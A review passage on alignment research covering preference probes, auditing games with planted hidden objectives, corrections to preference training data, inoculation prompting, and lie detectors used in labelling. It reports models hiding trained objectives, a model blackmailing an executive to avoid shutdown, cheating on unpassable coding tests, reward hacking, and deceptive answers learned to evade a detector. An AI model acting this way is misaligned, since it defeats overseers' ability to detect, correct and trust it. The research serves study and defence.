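If the direction represents a preference, its score for a task should change when the preference does. Gilg and colleagues told the models that they adore or hate a subject, such as cheese, and measured both the models' choices and the probe's scores. On tasks about the targeted subjects, changes in the choices and scores had a correlation of about 0.95. In a finer test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography that the model was to adopt. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the task matching that sentence first out of 50.

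In the most informative test, Gemma was asked to play a cruel character. The probe, trained on the ordinary assistant, normally scores answers to harmful requests lower than answers to harmless ones, but under the cruel character it scored them higher. The text-embedding probe's scores didn't reverse, which suggests that Gemma's direction tracks what the current character favours rather than a fixed idea of harm. In Qwen, the gap between the scores shrank but didn't reverse.

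The probe failed when the team changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt. After they fine-tuned the model to be a sadist, the ordinary model's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. A new probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71, so the information was still there in another form. In a smaller Llama model fine-tuned into various characters, the old probe partly carried over. The failure in Qwen is more worrying for interpretation-based alignment, because training changes weights. A developer who finds a preference direction before training can't assume it measures the same thing afterwards.

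Both teams also found that their directions affect behaviour very different from the choices they started with. Adding the preference direction throughout a prompt raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated in about 5% of attempts when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and in about 70% when they added it. In one attempt where it cheated, the text showed no sign of desperation, so a person reading only the transcript would have missed the cause.

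These experiments are still interventions. A test of prediction would measure an unsteered model's activations in one setting and use them to predict its behaviour in another. The tests with cheese and with characters come closest to this, but they mostly concern the same kind of choice between tasks. Zhou and Ackerman found that preferences inferred from such choices didn't predict how well models worked for a cause. Repeating their experiment with a preference direction in place of fitted utilities would show whether activations predict this better.

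### Planting a preference for investigators to find

Nobody knows every preference an ordinary model has learned, so nobody can say how many an investigation missed. Researchers get around this by training a known preference into a model and asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), one team trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. This imitates a real danger of preference training, that a model learns to get high scores from the reward model instead of helping the user.

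Four other teams then investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success relied heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without any data failed. The game is therefore weaker evidence that reading activations works than the three successes suggest, because the successful teams could combine several sources, and searching the data may have been the most important.

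Sheshadri and colleagues turned such games into a benchmark with a language model as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations that display it or documents that describe it. Then they trained the models not to confess, either on example answers that don't confess or with KTO, which also penalizes confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination.

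The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. In the automated versions of the tools, another language model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. The investigator submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives success rates over all the models.

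| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text (automated) | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages (automated) | 53.2% |
| Chat, and dictating the first words of answers (automated) | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

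Tools that use the activations helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and their discretion by imitation. For these models, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across five such tools. It stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from conversations and fell by three to four percentage points for models trained with KTO. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

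SAEs gave little benefit overall but made a clear difference in one case, where the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it saw active features about AI governance, asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. But two of the automated prompting tools in the table each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

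The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was part of the problem. One model had learned to write code that merely fits the tests it is given, and the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might have linked those features to the behavior. Even so, interpretability researchers often judge a method by whether someone who already knows the answer can see the right feature, and this experiment shows that doing so is much easier than finding the answer through an investigation.

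KTO is itself a preference method, and using it to reward discreet answers and penalize confessions removed many of the confessions but left the behaviour in place. Ordinary preference data could have a milder version of this effect if labellers dislike answers in which a model admits to something unpleasant.

### From planted preferences to natural ones

An investigator that finds 58% of planted behaviours might find a smaller share of the preferences a model picked up by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a preference learned from many varied comparisons may be more spread out. The people who plant behaviours also choose ones they can describe in a sentence, and an investigator is likely to think of similar descriptions.

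In other ways, natural preferences may be easier to find than planted ones. Developers don't usually train models to hide them, and some are obvious in ordinary answers. In AuditBench, chat alone was enough to find flattery reliably, even though the models had been trained not to confess to it.

AuditBench is easier than a real audit because the investigator knew that there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without lowering its score. In practice, each wrong guess takes time to check or leads to an unnecessary correction. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included models with nothing to find. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flags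 half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The team also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

AuditBench's own results give the best reason for caution. The 14 behaviours were the same in every condition, but the success rate for finding them depended strongly on how the researchers had planted them. Averaged over the tools, the rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and by imitation, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and with KTO. If the rate doesn't carry over from one planting method to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to preferences that nobody planted.

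Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The agent also found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, such as a "spiritual bliss" state that the model could fall into. Nobody can calculate what share of Claude 4's unplanted behaviours it found, because there is no complete list of them.

A better test would use preferences that arose by accident but that other evidence has since established. Examples include the habits that Bhalla and colleagues predicted from the Dolci dataset, such as inventing links on sensitive topics, which presumably nobody intended to teach. Investigators could try to find these habits in the trained model without access to the dataset. The sample would be biased, because an SAE had already made these habits visible in the data, but they would still resemble a natural preference more than a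 secret loyalty planted with 40,000 documents does.

### One preference or many habits

In auditing games, investigators assume that there is a distinct preference to find. In an ordinary model, "preference" may instead be a convenient name for many separate habits, such as refusing requests about weapons, avoiding repetitive work and agreeing with the user. Together, these habits could produce consistent choices without having anything in common inside the model.

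Gemma's preference direction is the strongest evidence for a shared representation. It controls choices between many kinds of tasks, both when Gemma acts as its ordinary assistant and when it acts as six other characters. Gilg and colleagues trained the direction only on choices between tasks, but it also distinguishes true statements from false ones, with a random true statement scoring higher than a random false one about nine times in ten.

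But a shared direction may only combine the outputs of separate mechanisms. Suppose different mechanisms respond to harm, tedium and falsehood, and each adds to a total that later layers use to choose. Steering the total would change every choice, even though removing one mechanism would leave the others unchanged. Steering experiments alone can't distinguish this arrangement from a single underlying preference.

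Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to each other that all predict the utilities, and they don't claim that their direction is the only one. When they trained a separate probe for each character, the directions were almost unrelated (average cosine 0.09), but each probe still predicted the other characters' choices to some extent. They caution that unrelated directions don't necessarily represent different features.

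The emotion vectors look more like many local influences. They respond to the emotion relevant to the current passage. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to find a lasting emotional state for each speaker. The resulting probe worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The vectors' effects also don't fit on a single scale from bad to good. In one test, the model's input reveals that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made the model blackmail the executive less often.

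On present evidence, models seem most likely to have both a common signal for comparing options and many local tendencies that feed into it, some left over from pretraining. Adjusting the common signal would risk changing much other behavior, as when steering Gemma's preferences also weakened its refusals. Correcting a single habit would be safer but would leave the others in place, including any that a probe trained on choices between tasks would miss because they don't affect those choices.

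## Choosing where to correct the training signal

Suppose an audit shows that a preference dataset rewards flattery. The developer could collect better comparisons, but that is slow and expensive. If the reward is made of readable parts, like Gaebler and colleagues' rubric, the developer could change the weight of one part. DPO has no explicit reward to change. Bhalla and colleagues looked for corrections that don't need one. They predicted what the Dolci dataset would teach a model, then tried to keep the model from learning the parts they didn't want.

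### Subtracting one concept from the reward

They start from the exact solution for the best policy, in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). They then treat the reward as a sum of scores, one for each concept that the labels favour:

r = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the solution becomes

new probability = starting probability × exp(s₁/β) × exp(s₂/β) × … / Z

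Each concept contributes its own factor. If s₁ is the score for flattery, then training on r − s₁ removes flattery's factor and leaves the others in place. In practice nobody knows s₁, so the developer estimates it with a probe, an SAE feature or a steering direction and chooses how much of it to subtract:

r′ = r − λs

This works cleanly only if the concepts are statistically independent, so that knowing how flattering an answer is does not help predict how warm or accurate it is. Bhalla and colleagues state this assumption, and several of their experiments test what happens when it fails.

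Suppose β = 0.2 and the starting model gives two answers equally often. Answer A gets a reward of 1.0, of which 0.6 is for flattery. Answer B gets 0.7, none of it for flattery. The gap is 0.3, and dividing it by β gives 1.5, so the trained model gives A 82% of the time. Subtracting the flattery reward with λ = 1 reduces A's reward to 0.4, so the gap becomes −0.3 and the trained model gives A only 18% of the time.

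Now suppose the probe mistakes warmth for flattery and gives B's friendly tone a score of 0.3. Both answers end up with 0.4, and the model chooses each half the time. A perfect probe with λ = 0.5 would also produce an even split, because both answers would end up with 0.7. So the developer can't tell from these choices whether the correction was too weak or partly penalized the wrong concept.

Doubling λ to 2 would bring A back down to 18% even with the confused probe, but it would also leave B with a reward of only 0.1. Before the correction, the model would have chosen a third answer with no warmth and a reward of 0.7 as often as B. After the correction, it would choose that answer over B 95% of the time, so the developer would have removed warmth along with the flattery.

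### Four places to intervene

Reward shaping makes the subtraction directly. In DPO, Bhalla and colleagues add the concept scores to the quantity inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × margin + λ × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the margin is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability during training minus the change in the rejected answer's. In the example, the labels imply a total of 0.3 in A's favour. The flattery scores contribute 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the policy contributes −0.3, which means it prefers B.

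Filtering changes the data instead. If the concept is flattery, the developer drops the pairs whose labels flattery seems to explain, or ignores only the tokens that express it, so that flattery no longer predicts which answer is preferred.

An inoculation prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, for example by telling the model to flatter the user, and the developer removes it afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as before. Without a correction, training would move the odds of A against B from even to about 4.5 to 1. Suppose the prompt alone raises the odds to 20 to 1. Training with the prompt in place then has to divide them by about 4.5 to bring them down to 4.5 to 1. If the model makes the same change when the prompt is absent, the odds fall from even to 1 to 4.5, and it again chooses A 18% of the time.

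Steering during training works the same way, except that the developer adds a direction for flattery to the activations. This direction supplies the flattery, so the weights don't have to learn it. The developer stops adding the direction when training ends.

Inoculation and steering also assume that what the model learns with the intervention in place carries over unchanged when the intervention is removed. Reward shaping and filtering don't need this assumption, because the model sees the same kind of input during and after training.

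### Planted traits and formatting

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the four methods on traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B, including formality, overconfidence, and a habit of working goblins into explanations. They rewrote about 5% of the instruction-training answers to show the trait, then replaced about 5% of Dolci's preference pairs with new pairs in which only the chosen answer showed it. They changed the instruction data too because DPO can't easily strengthen a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. In the goblin experiment, the model discussed goblins in half its answers to benchmark questions.

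All four methods reduced the traits. Ignoring individual tokens worked less well for broad traits such as formality, which a few words can't account for. The test was fairly easy because the same language model wrote both the planted answers and the examples used to find each trait's direction. The directions also detected the traits almost perfectly on test examples. Real datasets don't come with clean examples of the unwanted concept that were produced in the same way as the answers containing it.

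The formatting experiment used a problem already present in Dolci. DPO on Dolci makes Llama use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The team tried to correct one of these styles at a time and tested several ways of detecting or steering each. They counted all five by searching the answers for the relevant characters, so no judge model could distort the result. They scored each correction from 0% (no change from ordinary DPO) to 100% (a return to the rate before DPO).

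Token filtering and reward shaping scored best overall, generally with little loss of benchmark accuracy. However, the overall score averages how much each style fell when the correction targeted a different style, so a method gets credit for changing styles it was supposed to leave alone. When the team separated the targeted style from the others, most methods had strong off-target effects. For example, a developer who only wanted fewer emoji would often have lost tables and bold text as well.

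Linear probes were especially prone to this. Bhalla and colleagues had included examples of one other style among each probe's negative examples to teach it the difference, but the probes still behaved like general detectors of heavy formatting. SAE features were more selective, perhaps because SAEs tend to split a broad concept into narrow ones, but they also reduced the targeted style less. If one feature responds to bold text in web formatting and another to bold text in mathematical documents, subtracting only one will only partly reduce the use of bold text.

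### Restoring refusals

DPO on Dolci also made models comply with more harmful requests, so here the team wanted to strengthen a concept, refusal, rather than remove one. They computed a refusal direction for each model from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how strongly each answer in the dataset activated it. They calculated these scores before DPO from a frozen copy of the model, so training the policy couldn't change them.

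Reward shaping strengthens a concept when λ is negative. With λ = −2, suppose the chosen answer complies and scores one unit lower on refusal than the rejected answer. The extra term is then +2, as if the model had already learned most of the preference, so the pair's initial pressure on the model falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If the chosen answer is instead the one that refuses, the extra term is −2 and the pressure rises to 0.88.

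The table shows the results on four models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over several safety benchmarks. The second is the percentage of requests the model complied with on a test of harmless requests designed to look suspicious.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Steering chosen answers | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
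| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Reward shaping gave the fewest harmful responses on every model, and benchmark accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues consider it the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping unnecessary refusals low. However, three of the four models complied with fewer harmless requests after reward shaping than before DPO, which makes this claim less convincing.

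Filtering looks better than the team's summary suggests. The team removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer most clearly refused and the chosen one didn't. On the 70-billion-parameter model, this cut harmful responses from 19.7% to 5.0%, and the model still complied with 94% of harmless requests. But filtering can only keep the model from learning what is in the data, whereas a developer can keep strengthening reward shaping until the model refuses as often as desired.

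For the two smallest models, the table shows the best of several settings for each method, and the strongest reward shaping performed best for both. A weaker setting might have given a better balance. The team left inoculation prompting out of this experiment because it did not consistently improve results.

### Steering the chosen or the rejected answer

Steering the chosen answers worked well on the 8-billion-parameter Llama but hardly at all on the 70-billion-parameter model. In this version, the team picked pairs in which the chosen answer refused more clearly than the rejected one, then pushed the activations away from refusal while the model processed the chosen answer. This was meant to make the model learn to refuse more strongly to overcome the push.

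To see what had gone wrong, they steered the finished models along the original refusal direction at varying strengths and recorded how often each one refused. Models trained by the other methods responded much as the starting model did. Models trained by steering the chosen answers responded less, mainly when steered towards compliance. Recomputing the direction from the trained model restored only part of the effect, so a shift in the refusal direction could not fully explain the weaker response.

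The most likely explanation is that strengthening refusal wasn't the only way to lower the loss. The training targets were refusals, while the steering pushed the model away from refusing. Training could also lower the loss by making the model's output depend less on the steered direction, which leaves a weaker refusal mechanism afterwards.

The team also tried steering the rejected answers instead, in pairs that train the model not to refuse. If steering already makes the rejected refusal unlikely, the pair adds little training signal and leaves no conflict for training to work around. (The main text calls this positive steering, but the results list a negative strength, which fits the reasoning better.) On the 70-billion-parameter model, harmful responses fell to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% when steering the chosen answers, and the model still complied with 98.8% of harmless requests. The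 refusal direction also kept more of its effect. However, the simpler filtering method produced fewer harmful responses.

### Supplying a concept or removing it

This use of steering comes from preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They compute a persona vector for a trait such as "evil" in much the same way as the refusal direction, using one prompt to elicit the trait and another to elicit its opposite. They add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

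Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed the same year, instead removes the concept from the activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without using it. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the concept lies along the first coordinate. CAFT changes the activation to (0, 4), while preventative steering with a strength of 5 changes it to (8, 4).

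The methods also differ in what the developer has to know beforehand. For preventative steering, the developer has to name the trait and have a prompt that brings it out. CAFT looks for the concept by comparing the model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run. A person or a language model then reads the texts that most activate each main direction of change and decides which directions to remove. This can reveal a concept nobody had thought of, but it requires an extra training run and depends on the reader's judgement.

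Casademunt and colleagues reported that CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold in a test of emergent misalignment without harming performance on the training task. Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared both methods in nine experiments on several families of models. Each dataset taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. One dataset contained French answers that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

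On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting both offered a better trade-off than CAFT between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. However, Riché and colleagues modified CAFT by taking the directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, which they expected to make the concept easier to isolate. The results also varied a lot between experiments.

One reason removal might fail is that the model can learn to express the concept in another way. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model trained on mathematics written in pirate-speak. If the pirate directions are removed from the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, the model eventually learns the same style in a different way. Goodfire concludes that a correction shouldn't work against what the model learns from the data. This warning may not fully apply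 to CAFT, which removes the concept from the activations as well as the gradient, and the essay cites CAFT as an inspiration.

Supplying the concept can cause problems in reinforcement learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that an "evil" persona vector was excellent at preventing broad misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates fixed answers, but could stop the model from learning the task at all in reinforcement learning. This may be because a model steered towards evil rarely writes a good answer for the training to reward. Riché and colleagues note that inoculation prompts can also make a model try more of the unwanted strategies during reinforcement learning.

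Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results without steering, by mixing ordinary safe examples into the training data. They chose the examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model, relative to the aligned model's loss. If the aligned model's loss on an answer is 1.0 and the misaligned models' average loss is 1.5, the answer scores (1.5 − 1.0) / 1.0 = 0.5. They excluded refusals, which would otherwise have dominated the selection and made the trained models less coherent. The method requires some misaligned models, but no direction or named concept.

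Both comparisons favour a method proposed by the team that ran them. Neither tests training on preference pairs, so the experiments on Dolci remain the more relevant evidence for that setting.

### What an inoculation prompt leaves behind

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly also tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. This fits the earlier example, in which a prompt that leaves the odds unchanged accounts for none of the reward. But in a test of sycophancy, three instructions brought out a lot of sycophancy and still worked poorly as inoculation.

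Inoculation prompting therefore struggles with behaviours that a prompt can't produce. Riché and colleagues tried it on three of these, including hate speech that a safety-trained model refuses to write and a cipher the model didn't know. It was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of the three cases.

Their own method trains the unwanted trait into an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They freeze this adapter while training a second one on the real task, then discard the first. All three versions of the method did well on these difficult cases. The simplest version suppressed unwanted traits strongly on average but kept less of the wanted ones than preventative steering did. The results are too uncertain to say how much better the adapters are overall. An adapter with random weights did no better than ordinary training, so the benefit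 comes from what the adapter has learned.

When a prompt does bring out the behaviour, inoculation can work well. Riché and colleagues cite Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used it in production reinforcement learning and reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%.

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may still learn to behave badly, but only when it sees a similar prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with an inoculation prompt and then tested them with other prompts. Even "You write secure code" brought the misalignment back. Inoculation prompts that mentioned malice prevented misalignment better than those that mentioned being evil.

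In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that some training methods, including inoculation prompting, can produce models that give no misaligned answers on standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue. They still think inoculation prompting may be worth using, since it often removes the misalignment that appears without a cue and makes misalignment less frequent when a cue is present. But a developer who checks only the standard tests could wrongly conclude that the misalignment is gone.

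In the earlier example's terms, the model has learned to flatter when asked but has not learned to flatter less otherwise. The assumption that the change carries over has failed, at least for prompts that resemble the training prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* found the same leakage with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt or only shared its sentence structure. The plain adapter left no new triggers of this kind. An automated search for other triggers also found none, though the team treats this as weak evidence.

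Activations may help developers find the triggers. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt is more likely to bring back the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but a developer could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test.

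*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The resulting models were less misaligned than models without the inoculation, but they still gave misaligned answers at rates well above zero. They did worse than models trained with inoculation prompting on questions like those in the fine-tuning data, and about equally well on others.

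### Behaviours that combine several concepts

Bhalla and colleagues had the most difficulty correcting four habits that models learn from Dolci only for certain kinds of prompt. The table shows the result of the best correction they found for each. Lower numbers are better.

| Behaviour after training on Dolci | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing which benchmark a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) |
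| Questionable fan fiction, average rating | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (keyword filter) |
| Invented links on sensitive topics, 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 (link filter) |
| Praising the user in physics answers, average rating | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it reversed about 15% of the increase that DPO had caused. Interpretability helped discover this problem but added little to the solution. The successful correction was the simplest one, which searched the chosen answers for web addresses and dropped the 9,732 pairs that contained any. Reward shaping with a learned direction reduced the number of invented links only to 399 at its strongest setting and slightly increased it at its weakest.

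Each of these behaviours is a combination, such as praising users in physics answers. Subtracting a score for physics plus a score for praise would also penalize praise in other subjects and the majority of physics answers, which contain no praise. The developer can instead apply the correction only to the relevant pairs. The team tried this for benchmark recognition by adding a fixed amount to the margin of the targeted pairs, but the rate fell only from 25% to 23%. Dropping the whole cluster of prompts raised it to 28%. The model was probably learning the habit from other pairs as well.

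A weak signal in the data also limits what reward shaping can do. The team tried to reduce general sycophancy, which DPO on Dolci barely changes. Stronger shaping returned sycophancy to roughly its level before DPO but no lower, and eventually benchmark accuracy began to fall. By contrast, stronger shaping made the model steadily more playful, though its accuracy also fell steadily.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that corrections need to account for how concepts relate to one another. For example, emoji and tables are both part of a broader formatting style, and a developer may want to reduce one without changing the rest. One option they suggest is to remove the part of a narrow concept's score that a broader concept already predicts. In the flattery example, that would mean estimating how much of the probe's score comes from warmth and subtracting only the remainder. The correction would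 then not penalize B for its friendly tone, and the model would choose A 18% of the time, as intended.

They haven't tested this, and it requires answers that are warm without flattering and answers that flatter without warmth, which the developer would have to find or write. If nearly every flattering answer in the data is also warm, the calculation can't separate the two concepts' contributions to the score and may leave much of the flattery in the reward. With enough examples of both kinds, ordinary preference training might teach the distinction without any correction, so a fair test would use the same new examples for both approaches.

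## Using a lie detector to decide which labels need checking

The corrections tried on Dolci dealt with preferences already recorded. A developer can also use a probe earlier, during labelling, to decide which answers an expert should check. This matters when plausible lies fool ordinary labellers, who may then prefer a lie to a less pleasing truth. Training on those preferences makes such lies more common. Experts would catch more of these lies, but having them check every answer in a large dataset would cost too much.

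*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests a compromise called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), in which a probe flags suspicious answers and experts check only those. This is the most direct test of combining interpretability with preference training, because the probe's reading of the activations changes the preference labels and the training that follows is ordinary.

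### From a probe to a preference label

The experiments use DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations that Cundy and Gleave created with language models. Each contains background facts, a question, one truthful answer and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app's log shows that a glitch made the app recommend inappropriate content to underage users. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

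In SOLiD, trusted labellers first mark the truthful and deceptive answers in 5% of the pairs. A simple probe trained on these labels uses the activations in the model's middle layer at the end of an answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be a lie. The developer chooses a threshold and runs the probe on the rest of the data. Answers that score above the threshold go to a trusted labeller, and the others go to a cheap one. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate (the share of lies that the probe flags), but also the false positive rate (the share of honest answers that it flags).

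Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with fixed rewards. A truthful answer gets 1 point. A flagged lie gets −1, because the trusted labeller recognizes it, and an unflagged lie gets 2, because the cheap labeller prefers it to the truth. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rewards into choices, so an unflagged lie beats the truthful answer 73% of the time and a flagged lie beats it 12%. The developer then trains on the resulting preferences as usual, without using the probe again.

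If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

At a detection rate of 80%, the average reward for lying is −0.4, well below the 1 point for telling the truth. Telling the truth earns more on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies, but only if the model can't predict which lies the detector will miss. An unflagged lie still earns the highest reward, so training could also produce a model that lies only when the detector will miss it.

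### What decided whether the model became honest

Cundy and Gleave mostly trained Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o judge whether its new answers were deceptive. FAR.AI, the research organization behind the study, reports in its summary *Avoiding AI Deception* that models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught 60–70% of lies. When it caught more than 80%, they lied in less than 25%. At a detection rate of 65%, the average lie earns only 0.05 points, so the general reward for lying doesn't fully explain the deceptive models' behavior. They had learned to tell lies that the detector misses. A more sensitive detector leaves fewer such lies in the data for models to learn from.

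The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 68%, strengthening the penalty reduced deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At about 90%, strengthening it made much less difference. The penalty helps because it keeps the policy close to a mostly honest model (about 22% of the original Llama's answers were deceptive). With a dishonest starting model, the penalty would presumably preserve the dishonesty.

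The amount of exploration also mattered. GRPO, an on-policy method, generates several answers to each prompt and learns from their scores, so it can find kinds of answer that aren't in the dataset, while DPO learns only from the stored pairs. At realistic detection rates, DPO kept deception under 25%, and the strength of its KL penalty made no significant difference.

One can estimate how a model would behave if it learned only how often lies are preferred. At a detection rate of 80%, lies are preferred in about 24% of comparisons (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 73%), which is close to the upper end of DPO's results. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learns this overall rate but can't learn much about which lies the detector misses.

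They recommend a lie detector with a true positive rate above 90%, off-policy training such as DPO, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. However, they acknowledge that on-policy methods generally produce better models.

They also tried a detector built from SAE features whose descriptions mention deception or related ideas. It gave a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer 90.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the probe on raw activations. The probe was also better when each had only 300 labelled examples, where named features might be expected to help most. SOLiD needs only a good detector, so the features' descriptions brought no advantage here.

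### Larger models

It wasn't obvious whether SOLiD would work better or worse on larger models. Their activations separate lies from honest answers more clearly, which helps the detector, but their reward models may learn more precisely which lies go unpunished. To make this easier to learn, Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact points instead of on which answer won. The policy generally became more deceptive at a given detection rate.

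In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used on-policy reinforcement learning, the riskier option in the earlier study, and adjusted the KL penalty automatically during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point.

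When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. Undetected deception fell reliably with size only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. The team ran each setting only once for the largest model.

To compare runs fairly, the team evaluated all of them at the same fixed threshold, which flags an answer only if the probe gives it at least a 99.9% probability of being a lie. This is stricter than the threshold used for labelling, which would have flagged some of the "undetected" lies. The figures therefore don't mean that 14% of answers got past a detector that catches 99% of lies.

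A bigger problem is that larger models lied less even before this training. The smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they tend to invent facts, and the largest less than 20% of the time. The team found that the model's deception rate just before reinforcement learning and the strength of the reward model's preference for undetected lies predicted the final policy's deception rate about equally well. The fall from 34% to 14% is therefore encouraging for SOLiD as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the detector. Training models of each size with the same number of randomly chosen expert checks would help separate the detector's effect from the effect of starting with a more honest model.

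### How many answers the experts have to check

Cundy and Gleave compare SOLiD with random checks on paper. If f is the share of answers that are lies and N is the number of answers, SOLiD needs

trusted labels = (lies needed to train the probe) / f + N × [TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The first term is the cost of finding enough lies to train the probe, and the second is the cost of checking the flagged answers.

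Half of the answers in DolusChat are lies. With 120,000 answers, 3,000 lies to train the probe, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 6,000 + 48,600 = 54,600 trusted labels. The same number of random checks would cover 45.5% of the answers, so the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 3 × 0.455, or about 0.64. This is still less than the reward for a truthful answer, so random checks would also favour honesty.

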